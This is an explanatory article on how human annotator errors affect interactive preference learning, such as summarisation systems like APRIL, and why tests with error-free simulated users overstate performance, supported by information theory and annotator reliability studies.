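# Imperfect human annotators in interactive learning, and why tests with simulated perfect users overstate performance

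## Interactive learning and the simulated user

In interactive learning, software improves by asking a person questions. The person might correct a translation, rate a film or pick the better of two summaries, and the software adjusts to the answer. This person, called the annotator, may be a paid worker, a study participant or the system's own user. Researchers have built interactive systems for translation, search, robot control and summarisation, and developers train chatbots on human preferences in much the same way.

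Human annotators are slow and expensive, so researchers do most of their testing with a simulated user, a program that answers the system's questions in place of a person. In much of this work, the simulated user never makes a mistake. Real annotators do make mistakes, which raises the question of how well the results hold when people give the answers.

### One round of interactive summarisation

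Summarising a set of news articles illustrates the process well, because no single summary suits everybody. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) gives the example that Lee Harvey Oswald's shooting of President Kennedy is important in a summary of the assassination but much less so in one about Kennedy's childhood. Readers of the same articles also disagree about which concepts are important. *Joint Optimization of User-desired Content in Multi-document Summaries* (P.V.S and Meyer, 2017) cites two earlier measurements of this agreement, with scores of 0.13 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

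The system that Gao and colleagues built, APRIL, makes summaries by copying sentences out of the articles. Before the user arrives it assembles a pool of candidates for the topic. In the experiments this pool held 5,000 summaries of at most 100 words, each a random selection of sentences. A round then goes like this:

1. The system shows the user two summaries from the pool.
2. The user picks the better one.
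3. The system stores the answer and revises its estimate of what this user wants.
4. Using the new estimate, it chooses a fresh summary and pairs it with one the user has just read.

Because one summary carries over each time, ten rounds mean reading eleven summaries instead of twenty.

The user's pick is preference feedback. It indicates which option is better, but not by how much. People find such feedback fairly easy to give. In a study with 12 participants, Gao and colleagues found that choosing between two summaries took 43 seconds on average, while marking the important word pairs in a single summary took 102. But each choice carries at most one bit of information. One earlier translation system needed hundreds of thousands of preferences from a simulated user before its performance settled.

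Real users will answer only a limited number of questions, so researchers fix a query budget, the number of questions the system may ask. Experiments with APRIL, which asks users to compare summaries, used budgets of 10, 50 and 100. P.V.S and Meyer, whose users mark important concepts, stopped at ten rounds because they thought it unrealistic to expect more patience. They also cite usability research that puts the figure at three to five.

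Because the user answers so few questions, the choice of questions matters a good deal. In active learning, the system makes that choice. APRIL can favour candidates whose quality is uncertain, candidates that resemble many others in the pool (so that an answer generalises), pairs of very dissimilar candidates, or pairs with a large estimated difference in quality. However, the most informative comparison may also be one that a person finds hard to make.

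Once the budget runs out, a second stage writes the final summary by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It makes 3,000 practice attempts and scores each one with the estimate learned from ten human answers, so any mistake in that estimate affects all 3,000 scores.

### From choices to scores

The system estimates utility, a number that represents how good an option is to the annotator. The difference in utility between two options is the utility gap. Nobody can observe utility directly, so the system needs a rule that connects it to the choices people make.

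The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. A book on chatbot training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives it in two equivalent forms. In the first, every option has a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers option i to option j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

If the strength is e raised to the power of the utility u, the probability depends only on the utility gap:

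$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

If two summaries have utilities of 5.02 and 3.99, the gap is 1.03, and the model predicts that the annotator will choose the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.03), or about 74% of the time. With a gap of zero, the annotator is equally likely to choose either summary. With a gap of 5, the annotator chooses the better one more than 99% of the time.

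A learning system uses the model in reverse, looking for the utilities that make the annotator's choices most probable. The more surprising an answer is, the larger the correction in that update. Suppose the system gave the first summary a 0.74 chance of being chosen. If the annotator picks it, the estimated utility gap widens in proportion to 0.26. If the annotator picks the other one, the gap shrinks in proportion to 0.74, nearly three times as much. The larger correction is sensible when the surprising answer is right, but it also means that a mistaken answer moves the estimate further than the correct one would have. APRIL is partly protected against this because it averages the learned score with a fixed formula for summary quality that needs no human input.

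A reward model learns from feedback to predict how an annotator would score an option. APRIL's is small, a weighted sum of 200 text features. For chatbots, developers usually take a large language model and add an output that produces a single score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the Bradley–Terry objective as the most common way to train reward models. It also warns against treating preference data as ground truth, since people make these judgements under time pressure and from ambiguous instructions, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) points out that a reward model is itself essentially a simulated user, because once trained it stands in for the annotators.

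### How to build a simulated user

A simulated user must be able to compare any two candidates the system might show it. Standard summarisation datasets make this easy because they include human-written reference summaries of the same articles. The researcher scores each candidate by its similarity to the references, treats that score as the user's utility, and programs the simulated user to answer every question based on it. The system being tested receives only the answers, not the references.

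The score is usually ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). *ROUGE* (2004) introduced the measure, which gives a summary a higher score the more words, word sequences and word pairs it shares with summaries written by people.

For APRIL, Gao and colleagues combined three versions of ROUGE. They count single words (R₁), pairs of adjacent words (R₂), and a mixture of single words and word pairs with gaps allowed between them (R_SU4):

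$$U^* = \frac{10}{3}\left(\frac{R_1}{0.47} + \frac{R_2}{0.22} + \frac{R_{SU4}}{0.18}\right)$$

The divisors are roughly the best scores that any selection of sentences from the articles could reach, so the maximum utility is about 10. For comparison, P.V.S and Meyer report average scores of 0.374, 0.090 and 0.118 for a strong automatic summariser on a 2004 benchmark, which gives a utility of about 6.2.

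One candidate summary in the APRIL study, about Clarence Thomas's nomination to the US Supreme Court, has a utility of 6.52, although it contains the same sentence twice and breaks off in the middle of another. A candidate with a utility of 1.46 gives much of its space to radio and television listings. Hardly anyone would dispute that ranking. When two candidates' scores are closer, it is much less clear that a particular reader would prefer the higher-scoring one, and the reference summaries reflect someone else's judgment of what mattered. The APRIL researchers' 2018 paper cites a study in which human preferences correlated highly with ROUGE, while their 2019 article says that ROUGE cannot precisely reflect what real users require.

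Once the researcher has fixed a utility, every question has a correct answer. *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) uses the name "perfect oracle" for a simulated user that always prefers the option with the higher true score. Shown the summaries that score 5.02 and 3.99, it picks the first every time, and it would do the same if the second scored 5.01. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expected number of wrong answers in 100 is 26 for the first pair and very nearly 50 for the second. Testing with a perfect oracle therefore leaves out the errors that the learner was designed to handle.

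The same researchers called the assumption unrealistic because real users sometimes misjudge, especially when two candidates are of similar quality. They therefore also ran simulations with noisy oracles, which give some wrong answers according to a stated rule. A year later they wrote that all the earlier evaluations they knew of had relied on a perfect oracle. That claim is slightly too broad, given their own noisy simulations, but they had used a perfect oracle to produce the summaries that people judged in the 2018 paper.

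Other work on interactive text systems uses similar simulated users. P.V.S and Meyer's simulated user marks a concept as important exactly when it occurs in the reference summary. *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation* (2019) derives utilities for summaries and answers to questions from ROUGE, then adds errors. *Make The Most of Prior Data* (2022) also adds errors to an oracle that prefers the higher ROUGE score, on the grounds that perfect selection is impossible in real applications. *SumRecom* (2024) uses simulated users in every experiment except one human evaluation.

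*Evaluating Interactive Summarization* (2020) treats the simulated perfect user more carefully than most papers do. Its oracle asks for exactly the facts that the reference summaries contain, and the paper presents the result as an upper bound, so readers need not mistake it for a forecast of real performance. A second simulated user, which clicks the system's suggested queries in order without judgement, provides a lower bound. The paper plots real users' sessions alongside both.

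### Why researchers simulate

The obvious reason to simulate users is cost. P.V.S and Meyer say that collecting enough data from people for all the settings of their models would be too expensive, and a rough calculation for APRIL supports this. To test one way of choosing questions at a budget of 100, Gao and colleagues averaged 20 runs on each of 30 topics, which required 60,000 answers. At 43 seconds each, a person would need over 700 hours to give them. Gao and colleagues compared 56 settings of their selection rule, and testing them all this way with people would have taken about 40,000 hours, whereas a program can run unattended.

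People also change as they answer. Someone who has read the articles and ten summaries knows the topic and may be tired of it, so a second system tested on the same person is not tested under the same conditions. Researchers can reset a simulated user as often as the experiment requires. For this reason, Balog and Zhai (2023) suggest in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* that simulation may be the only way to run reproducible experiments on interactive systems. Simulation also lets researchers vary one trait at a time, such as patience, and observe the effect.

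A simulated user also provides a known right answer. After a session, a researcher can rank all 5,000 candidates by their true utility and check how closely the system's ranking matches, which isn't possible with a real user. But this comparison only measures how well the system recovered the utility that the researcher wrote down, which may not resemble anything a person would want.

Balog and Zhai argue that a simulation need not be exact. Their main example is the testing of search engines on fixed collections of documents, only some of which human assessors have judged for relevance. The missing judgements tend to change little about which engine is found to be better. Comparing systems requires less accuracy than measuring how useful any one of them is, so a cruder simulation may be enough. Their tutorial slides, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems on the Web*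 (2024), place simulation in the middle of the process, where it narrows down the candidates that researchers should then test with real users.

A perfect simulation in Balog and Zhai's sense would reproduce human behaviour in full, including mistakes. A perfect oracle, which makes no mistakes, is therefore an imperfect simulation. Their argument can justify using one only to compare systems, and only if including the mistakes would not change how the systems rank.

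That condition does not always hold. The same monograph describes search systems that did better in automatic tests but showed no improvement when real people used them. In another study, a standard automatic measure of search quality had no significant relationship with how well people did at their task. Users can also adapt. In one experiment, they were as successful with a deliberately degraded search engine as with the normal one. These failures come from search and involve more than wrong answers, so they are not conclusive for preference learning, but they do show that a ranking needs to be checked with real people.

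### Three claims in one result

A typical result with a perfect oracle might be that, after ten questions, method A produces summaries with a utility of 7 and method B produces summaries with a utility of 6 (invented numbers). This result includes three claims, and any one of them can be false even if another is true.

Taken as an absolute score, a simulated 7 for method A means that its users will get summaries worth 7. Suppose the simulation also ranks A above method B, but with people answering, A reaches only 6 and B only 5. The simulation overstated both scores, but a researcher who used it to choose A over B still chose correctly. The 7 is also only a measure of word overlap, because the same ROUGE scores often serve as both the simulated user and the judge of the final summary.

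The number of questions matters separately from the final quality. Method A might still get to 7 with human answers, but need forty of them. The system may then be useless if the people it was built for give up after ten.

The argument for imperfect simulation is meant to defend only the ranking of methods, the claim that A beats B. That ranking holds if human error reduces both methods' performance by about the same amount. Suppose A learns quickly because it asks about pairs that are nearly equal, while B sticks to easy comparisons. A perfect oracle answers both kinds of question equally well, but people make more mistakes on A's questions, so A could end up behind B, at 5 to B's 5.5.

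## Theory: what a wrong answer costs the learner

Whether human mistakes hurt method A more than method B depends on how much each method loses from a wrong answer. Information theory offers a way to calculate that loss.

### The information in one answer

Suppose the system has no idea which of two summaries a user would prefer. It lacks one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and a perfect oracle supplies all of it. An annotator with error rate e supplies less, because the system cannot tell the wrong answers from the right ones. Once the annotator has picked a summary, that summary is the better one with probability 1 − e, and the uncertainty that remains is

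$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

The binary entropy H(e) of the error rate e is 0 for an annotator who never errs and 1 for one who answers at random, so each answer supplies 1 − H(e) bits. This amount drops quickly as errors increase. An annotator who is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits per answer, and one who is right 75% of the time supplies 0.19.

The error rate e depends on the utility gap Δ, as in the Bradley–Terry model, whose logistic curve here gets an adjustable width w:

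$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta/w)}$$

The earlier examples used a width of 1. The table below uses a width of 2.14 on the 0–10 utility scale, a value from measurements of human judgement. A larger width means a flatter curve and more mistakes.

| Utility gap | Correct answers | Bits per answer | 1/(1 − 2e)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.01 | 74 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.04 | 19 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.14 | 5.3 |
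| 5 | 91% | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| Any gap, perfect oracle | 100% | 1 | 1 |

A human answer at a gap of 5 gives about fifteen times as much information as one at a gap of 1. A perfect oracle gives a full bit in both cases, so a system tested with a perfect oracle gets equal credit for asking either question.

### How many more answers the system needs

The last column of the table is the factor by which the number of answers must grow to make up for the errors. To see where it comes from, count each right answer as +1 and each wrong answer as −1. After n independent answers the expected total is n(1 − 2e), while chance moves the total up or down by about √n at most. If the total has to exceed the chance variation by some margin k, then

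$$n(1-2e) \ge k\sqrt{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{k^2}{(1-2e)^2}$$

An annotator who is right 61% of the time produces the same pattern of answers as someone who knows the answer 22% of the time, which is 1 − 2e, and tosses a coin the other 78%. The coin tosses carry no information and add variation that the informative answers have to overcome, which is why the number of answers needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)².

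At a gap of 1, a majority vote needs 49 independent answers to be right 95% of the time, which would use up nearly all of a 50-question budget on a single pair of summaries. At a gap of 5, a majority of three answers is right 98% of the time. Jamieson and Nowak derive the same factor for majority votes in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), which studies a system that ranks objects by asking about pairs.

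Voting on each question separately is not the most efficient way to deal with errors. Imagine placing a new summary in a list of 5,000 that the system has already ranked. With a perfect oracle, a binary search halves the list at each question and needs about 12. With a fixed error rate, the best possible search needs roughly

$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1-H(e)}$$

questions for a list of length n. This comes to about 22 if 9% of the answers are wrong and about 320 if 39% are. The search that Gretta and Price (2023) describe in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* gets close to this by keeping a probability for every position in the list. Each answer shifts the probabilities a little, and later answers can outweigh a wrong one. For a list of a billion items, it used 2.3 times fewer questions than a search that repeated each question until it was nearly sure. No cleverer design can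 do much better, since *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a matching lower limit on the expected number of questions.

The figure of 320 is too pessimistic for summaries, because it is calculated as if every comparison were as hard as the hardest. In a real search, the early comparisons are easy, and errors become more common as the system nears the right position. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population, where results near the true dose are close to coin tosses. They accept any position that is close enough. This seems reasonable for summaries, since a user loses little by receiving the slightly worse of two nearly equal ones. Close comparisons then mainly waste the query budget.

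### Why active learning is exposed

Active learning should avoid such waste. Its most common rule, uncertainty sampling, is to ask the question whose answer the system can predict with the least confidence. This makes sense with a perfect oracle, because an error-free answer provides, on average, as much information as the system's uncertainty beforehand. That uncertainty is greatest when both answers seem equally likely. If the system already assigns one answer a probability of 91%, even a perfect answer provides only 0.44 bits on average.

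With a human annotator, a 50% prediction can have two causes, which uncertainty sampling does not distinguish. The system may have too little data about the two summaries, in which case more data would reduce the uncertainty (called epistemic). Or the summaries may be so close in utility that the user chooses at random, and this aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the system collects.

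*Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation* traces this problem to how earlier summarisation systems, including APRIL, chose their questions. Under one of their rules, a candidate's uncertainty depends only on its estimated utility and is highest in the middle of the range. A mediocre summary therefore stays "uncertain" however many times the user has judged it, so the system may keep asking about it.

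A better rule needs a model that holds a range of plausible utilities for each candidate instead of a single estimate. The system can then calculate the expected information gain from a question:

$$I = H(y \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{f \mid D}\left[H(y \mid f)\right]$$

Here y is the answer, D is the data so far, and f is the set of utilities. The first term is the system's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the utilities exactly, which it cannot reduce.

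Three pairs of summaries can all have a predicted answer of 50% and still yield different amounts of information under the logistic curve above. If the two utilities are known to be equal, both terms are 1 bit and the question yields nothing. If the utilities are known to differ by 1, but not which is higher, the question yields 0.04 bits. If they are known to differ by 5, again in an unknown direction, it yields 0.57 bits. The most informative question is therefore one whose answer the system cannot predict but the user can give reliably.

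If the annotator never errs, the second term is zero for any pair with a real difference. Uncertainty sampling then gives each question the same value as expected information gain does. A test with a perfect annotator therefore hides the main weakness of uncertainty sampling. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this weakness "noise-seeking" behaviour and describes it as common in active learning.

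It is less certain how often the comparisons that the system predicts with low confidence are also hard for the user. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) assume that the two coincide, and give annotators a higher error rate on items that the model predicts with less confidence. This is plausible late in a session, when the system has settled the easy comparisons. At the start, the system has almost no information about the user, so its predictions are uncertain even for pairs that any reader would find easy. This effect may therefore do less harm with a budget of ten questions than with a budget of a hundred.

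Better selection rules still leave users with some close comparisons. *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation* also tests a rule that selects only candidates that might beat the current best. This saves the user from sorting poor summaries, but late in a search the candidates that could still beat the current best are likely to be close to it in quality.

### When the advantage over random questions shrinks

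Most theorists study a simpler task than summarisation. The learner must find, to within a tolerance ε, the point between 0 and 1 where the correct answer changes from no to yes. If every answer is correct, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε answers with randomly chosen questions and log(1/ε) with binary search. For ε = 0.01, that is roughly 100 answers versus 7. If some answers are wrong, how much of binary search's advantage remains depends on where the errors fall.

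In the mildest case, the error rate always stays below some limit β, which is itself below one half. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) shows that the number of questions is then multiplied by about 1/(1 − 2β)², the same factor as before. The growth is still logarithmic, so active learning needs more questions but keeps its large advantage on tasks like this one.

A logistic error curve does not satisfy that condition, because its error rate approaches one half as the gap approaches zero. Hanneke and Yang cover such cases with a number α that describes how rare questions with nearly random answers are, from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (there are none). For the line-searching task, active learning needs about (1/ε)^(2−2α) answers, while questions chosen at random need about (1/ε)^(2−α). If α is one half and the tolerance ε is 0.01, active learning needs about 100 answers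 and random questions need about 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. Their method estimates how noisy the answers to each question are, so it can stop requesting answers that are likely to be nearly random.

If the errors can take any form, active learning loses its exponential advantage. Matti Kääriäinen published this result in 2006 and concluded that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning". Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, explain the result with a single question that people answer "yes" with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. To learn which, the system needs on the order of 1/ε² answers, or 10,000 when ε is 0.01. It cannot reduce that number by choosing its questions well, because there is only one question to ask.

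He also found that the same limit can apply even when every answer is correct, if the learner's model cannot represent the true rule. APRIL's simple reward model probably cannot reproduce ROUGE exactly, so a perfect-oracle test of APRIL already includes some of this difficulty and leaves out only the part that comes from human error.

A smaller advantage remains even in the worst case. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that the main term in the number of questions is always lower for active learning than for random sampling, by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best rule the learner could have found. If that rule disagrees with 10% of the answers, active learning needs very roughly a tenth as many questions. If the rule disagrees with 40%, active learning needs about two fifths as many, and the constants that the theory leaves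 out could easily cancel a saving of that size. Hanneke points out that the result holds for every class of rules, which settles a question open for two decades.

Results for ranking are also fairly encouraging. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (2015) tested several active strategies on noisy comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, including one that simply sorts the items repeatedly. All of them produced better rankings noticeably faster than random questions did. Human error is therefore no reason to give up active learning, but the size of its advantage with a perfect oracle is a poor predictor of its size with people.

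### What an "I don't know" is worth

Many interfaces force users to choose even when they see no difference. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, worked out what a system gains if annotators can decline to answer. They compared two annotators on the line-searching task, both of whom become less reliable near the threshold. At a distance x from the threshold, each knows the answer with probability x^γ, where γ sets how quickly that probability falls as x shrinks. When they don't know the answer, the first annotator guesses and the second says he doesn't know.

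To reach a tolerance of ε, the system needs about (1/ε)^(2γ) answers from the guesser and about (1/ε)^γ from the annotator who declines. If γ is 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, that is 10,000 answers against 100, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The difference comes from the square in 1/(1 − 2e)². The system has to average out the guesser's errors, but with the other annotator it only has to wait for an answer, which is always right.

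The same reasoning applies to two summaries with a utility gap of 1. If annotators who did not know which was better always said so, about 77% of the replies would be "I don't know". Nine independent replies would still identify the better summary 95% of the time, with a guess if nobody answers. Reaching the same accuracy with forced choices takes 49 replies.

Refusals can carry information too. If annotators refuse more often as the questions approach the threshold, a rising refusal rate indicates that the threshold is near. Yan and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses this without knowing the error rates in advance. In preference learning, a refusal could suggest that two summaries are nearly equal and that the system should move on. This works only if refusals depend on closeness. Yan and colleagues give an example in which annotators decline 68% of the time across a stretch around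 the threshold, so refusals there don't help locate it. Users who decline because they are tired or have not read the texts would cause a similar problem.

A perfect oracle never needs to decline, so a test with one would show no benefit from adding the option.

### Errors that more answers do not remove

All the calculations so far assume random error, which is independent from one answer to the next. Given enough answers, random error no longer hides which of two options the annotator prefers. It does distort how strong the preference seems. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on training language models directly on people's preferences, proves that random flips pull the learned probability towards one half:

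$$P' = P + (1-2P)\,e$$

If P is the true probability of preferring one option and a share e of answers is reversed at random, the observed share preferring that option is P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e. When the quality gap between two summaries is 5, users choose the better one 91% of the time. If a faulty interface reverses 20% of their answers at random, the observed share falls to 75%, and the system infers a gap of 2.3. A gap of 1 shrinks to 0.6. The system still ranks the summaries correctly, but the gaps it infers stay wrong however many answers it collects.

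If e is known, the system can undo this by solving the equation for P. This means dividing by 1 − 2e, which also magnifies any sampling error in the observed share. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build this correction into language model training and prove that the upper bound on the remaining error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e). Restoring the original bound takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data, or about 2.8 times as much if 20% of the answers are flipped. Their proof assumes that the flips are independent and the flip rate is known, though in practice they tune the rate on held-out data.

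Systematic error recurs in the same direction, so collecting more answers makes the result worse and the system more confident in the wrong choice. Suppose annotators tend to pick the longer summary, and when the shorter one is better, they choose it only 40% of the time. For these pairs, the majority of 49 answers is right only 8% of the time, and the majority of 199 almost never.

Finding such errors in the data is hard because a consistent bias looks just like a preference. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates flipped answers that depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Its proposed method, tuned on clean validation data, detected between 70% and 98% of flipped answers in one set of tests. Two competing methods caught nearly every flip, but one also flagged up to 18% of sound answers and the other up to 37%. An interactive system with a new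 user has no clean answers to tune on.

Repeated answers from the same person may also not be independent. Jamieson and Nowak mention an optician who shows a patient one lens after another, asks "better or worse?", and repeats some comparisons in case of mistakes. The patient sees the lenses afresh each time, but someone who has just compared two summaries may remember the choice, or misread the same sentence in the same way, and then the second answer adds nothing. Even if the correlation between a person's repeated answers is only 0.2, any number of them gives less information than five independent answers, far short of the 49 needed at a gap of 1.

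Jamieson and Nowak call these errors persistent and consider them natural when all the answers come from one person. Their algorithm can tolerate some of them, but it needs more questions and guarantees only an approximately correct ranking. Data labelling projects usually deal with errors by collecting answers from many people, since the goal is a label that everyone should agree on. This doesn't work for a personal summary, because a vote among fifty readers shows what most of them want, not what this user wants. The system can still ask one user about many different pairs so that the errors cancel out, as long as the user doesn't make the same kind of mistake on all of them.

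### What the calculations assume

Each of these results assumes a rule for how annotators err, such as a fixed rate, a curve that depends on the utility gap, or a limit on the number of near-coin-tosses. The theory cannot confirm that people follow the rule. Most of the results also describe how the number of questions grows as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, leaving out constant factors that matter a great deal when only ten questions are allowed. Gretta and Price found that two earlier search algorithms, both with better growth rates than simple repetition, would need more questions than repetition for a list of any practical length.

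How much a learner gains from an annotator's answers also depends on how the errors are distributed. An annotator who errs on 25% of answers, whatever the gap between the two items in a pair, supplies 0.19 bits per answer. Another annotator might answer perfectly on half of the pairs and guess at random on the other half, and so also be wrong 25% of the time overall. This second annotator supplies an average of 0.5 bits per answer to a system that knows which pairs are which and asks about pairs at random, but nothing to a system that asks only about the pairs the annotator guesses on.

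## Measurements of how reliably people judge

Researchers have to show real pairs to real readers and compare their answers with some reference to find out which pairs people get wrong. For summaries, the most direct measurement is a small study that Gao and colleagues ran to prepare for their 2019 simulations.

### Twelve readers and ten pairs of summaries

The participants were 12 fluent English speakers from the researchers' university. They first read two 200-word abstracts about the topic, because the news was several years old and they needed background to judge what was important. Each then compared ten pairs of summaries from two news topics and picked the one in each pair that contained more important information. The researchers chose pairs whose utility differed by 1, 3, 5 or 7 on their ROUGE-based scale from 0 to 10, and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with that scale.

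Participants were right more often when the gap was wider. The pattern resembled a logistic curve, so the researchers fitted one by maximum likelihood, choosing the width that made the participants' answers most probable. The fitted width was 2.14, the value used in the earlier table of bits per answer.

| Utility gap | Pairs | Answers | Correct, according to the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 48 | 61% |
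| 3 | 3 | 36 | 80% |
| 5 | 2 | 24 | 91% |
| 7 | 1 | 12 | 96% |

The curve implies an average error rate of 23% across the ten pairs. That average depends heavily on which pairs the researchers chose. It would be 39% if all ten pairs had a gap of 1, and 4% if all ten had a gap of 7.

The article compares the curve with the answers to two of the pairs, both about Clarence Thomas. For summaries with utilities of 5.02 and 3.99, the curve gives a 61.8% chance of choosing the better one, and 7 of the 12 participants did so. For utilities of 6.52 and 1.46, it gives 91.4%, and all 12 chose the better one. The answers match the curve well, but this is a weak test because the researchers had fitted the curve to these same answers, and 7 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 85%.

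The study's small size limits it in other ways. Only one pair had a gap of 7, so anything peculiar about that pair affects the whole right-hand end of the curve. The curve also approaches 100%, which assumes that nobody clicks the wrong button or stops reading. If people slipped like this 5% of the time, 12 answers would still contain no slips more than half the time. Because a single width describes all 12 participants, the curve represents an average reader, who may be more careless than some participants and more careful than others.

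Participants rated the usability of giving preferences at 3.8 out of 5, and of marking important word pairs at 2.4. Preferences were also faster to give, but comparing the times is a little unfair to marking, because participants marked 7.2 word pairs on average in the 102 seconds they spent on one summary. The system therefore received several pieces of information, instead of the one it gets from a preference.

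### Agreement among translation raters

Researchers can also measure reliability without a utility scale, by comparing people's answers with each other. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) did this for German-to-English translations in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They selected 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed as much as possible on an automatic quality score. Fourteen raters chose the better translation in each pair or answered "no preference". Sixteen raters scored the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Raters saw a quarter of the material twice, at well-separated points, so the researchers could also check whether each person gave the same answer both times.

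The study reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the disagreement in the actual ratings, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On a five-point scale, ratings of 1 and 5 count as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

Correcting for chance can make a large difference. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which two annotators gave the same answer 97.75% of the time, but both gave one answer so often that chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two annotators, was −0.01. Their agreement was therefore no evidence that they could recognise the rare exceptions.

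Kreutzer's raters agreed with each other only a little better than chance:

| Ratings included | Between raters, 1–5 scale | Between raters, pairs | Same rater twice, 1–5 scale | Same rater twice, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Least disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The lower two rows for the 1–5 scale also include an adjustment for raters who tend to score high or low. On its own, this adjustment raises agreement between raters from 0.23 to 0.28.

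These alpha values can be converted into error rates. Suppose two raters choose between two options, each option is the better one half of the time, and both raters err independently at rate e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability (1 − e)² + e², and alpha equals (1 − 2e)². Making up for the errors takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many answers, which equals 1/α. An alpha of 0.24 between raters corresponds to an error rate of about 26% and roughly four times as many answers. The 0.51 for the same rater judging twice corresponds to 14% and twice as many. These conversions are rough, since the raters could also answer "no preference".

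The 14% figure is more relevant for a system that serves one user, because the system only has to learn what that user wants, and differences of opinion between users don't affect it. But 14% could understate how often raters make mistakes, since a rater who misreads a sentence the same way both times looks consistent.

Raters agreed with themselves somewhat better when choosing between two translations than when scoring them, but with 14 and 16 people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). They found choosing only slightly easier, rating it 5.7 against 4.8 for scoring on a scale where 10 is very easy. Their main complaint was having to choose between translations that were similar, or similarly bad.

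In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) called the common belief that pairs are easier to judge "false" for translation. They cite alphas of 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for pairs, calculated after filtering that kept 8 of the 16 people who gave scores and 5 of the 14 who compared pairs. Without filtering, the alphas are nearly equal at 0.23 and 0.24, so the evidence supports "no clear difference" better than either ranking.

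Raters who agreed with themselves also agreed more with each other, which suggests that some people are more careful than others. A translation company could keep only its best raters, but an interactive system cannot replace its only user. It can still avoid disputed items, and removing those improved agreement more among the pairwise raters than among the others. Part of that gain is automatic, because dropping the items with the most disagreement raises average agreement.

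### Preference data for language models

More recent measurements come from people who compare chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the one that best matches the situation of a single user. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own chat histories, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

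The participants preferred the same answer again 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for answers they had originally called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better". The groups are small (46 and 29 pairs), so the difference could be chance. Switching to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so not every change was a reversal. Still, the pattern matches the one in the summary study, and here the participants themselves judged the size of the gap between answers, rather than ROUGE. The researchers found the slight preferences so unreliable that they tested their reward model only on the clear ones.

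Harder comparisons also produced more disagreement in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), where 20 graduate students judged answers to 50 questions. Their inconsistency score, where 0 means full consistency, was 0.145 on an easy set of answers that clearly differed in quality and 0.332 on a hard set of uniformly good answers. The paper presents this as evidence that people struggle to keep their preferences consistent. However, different students judged the two orders in which each pair appeared, so some of the inconsistency must be ordinary difference of opinion.

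Experts also make errors. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had been instructed to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level. The lawyers picked the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time. The error rate of 33% is partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers made the task difficult on purpose. They rejected other ways of varying the quality as too easy, since an AI judge could tell those differences apart up to 90% of the time.

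When the researchers pooled the lawyers' choices for each task, the resulting order of the three levels had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, so much of the individual error evidently averaged out. The same lawyers did much worse with detailed scoring sheets, putting the better document ahead only 54.2% of the time and taking more than twice as long. The documents being compared got the same score on about three quarters of the individual criteria. The translation study used a single score out of five rather than a long list of legal criteria, which may explain why its result looks like the opposite.

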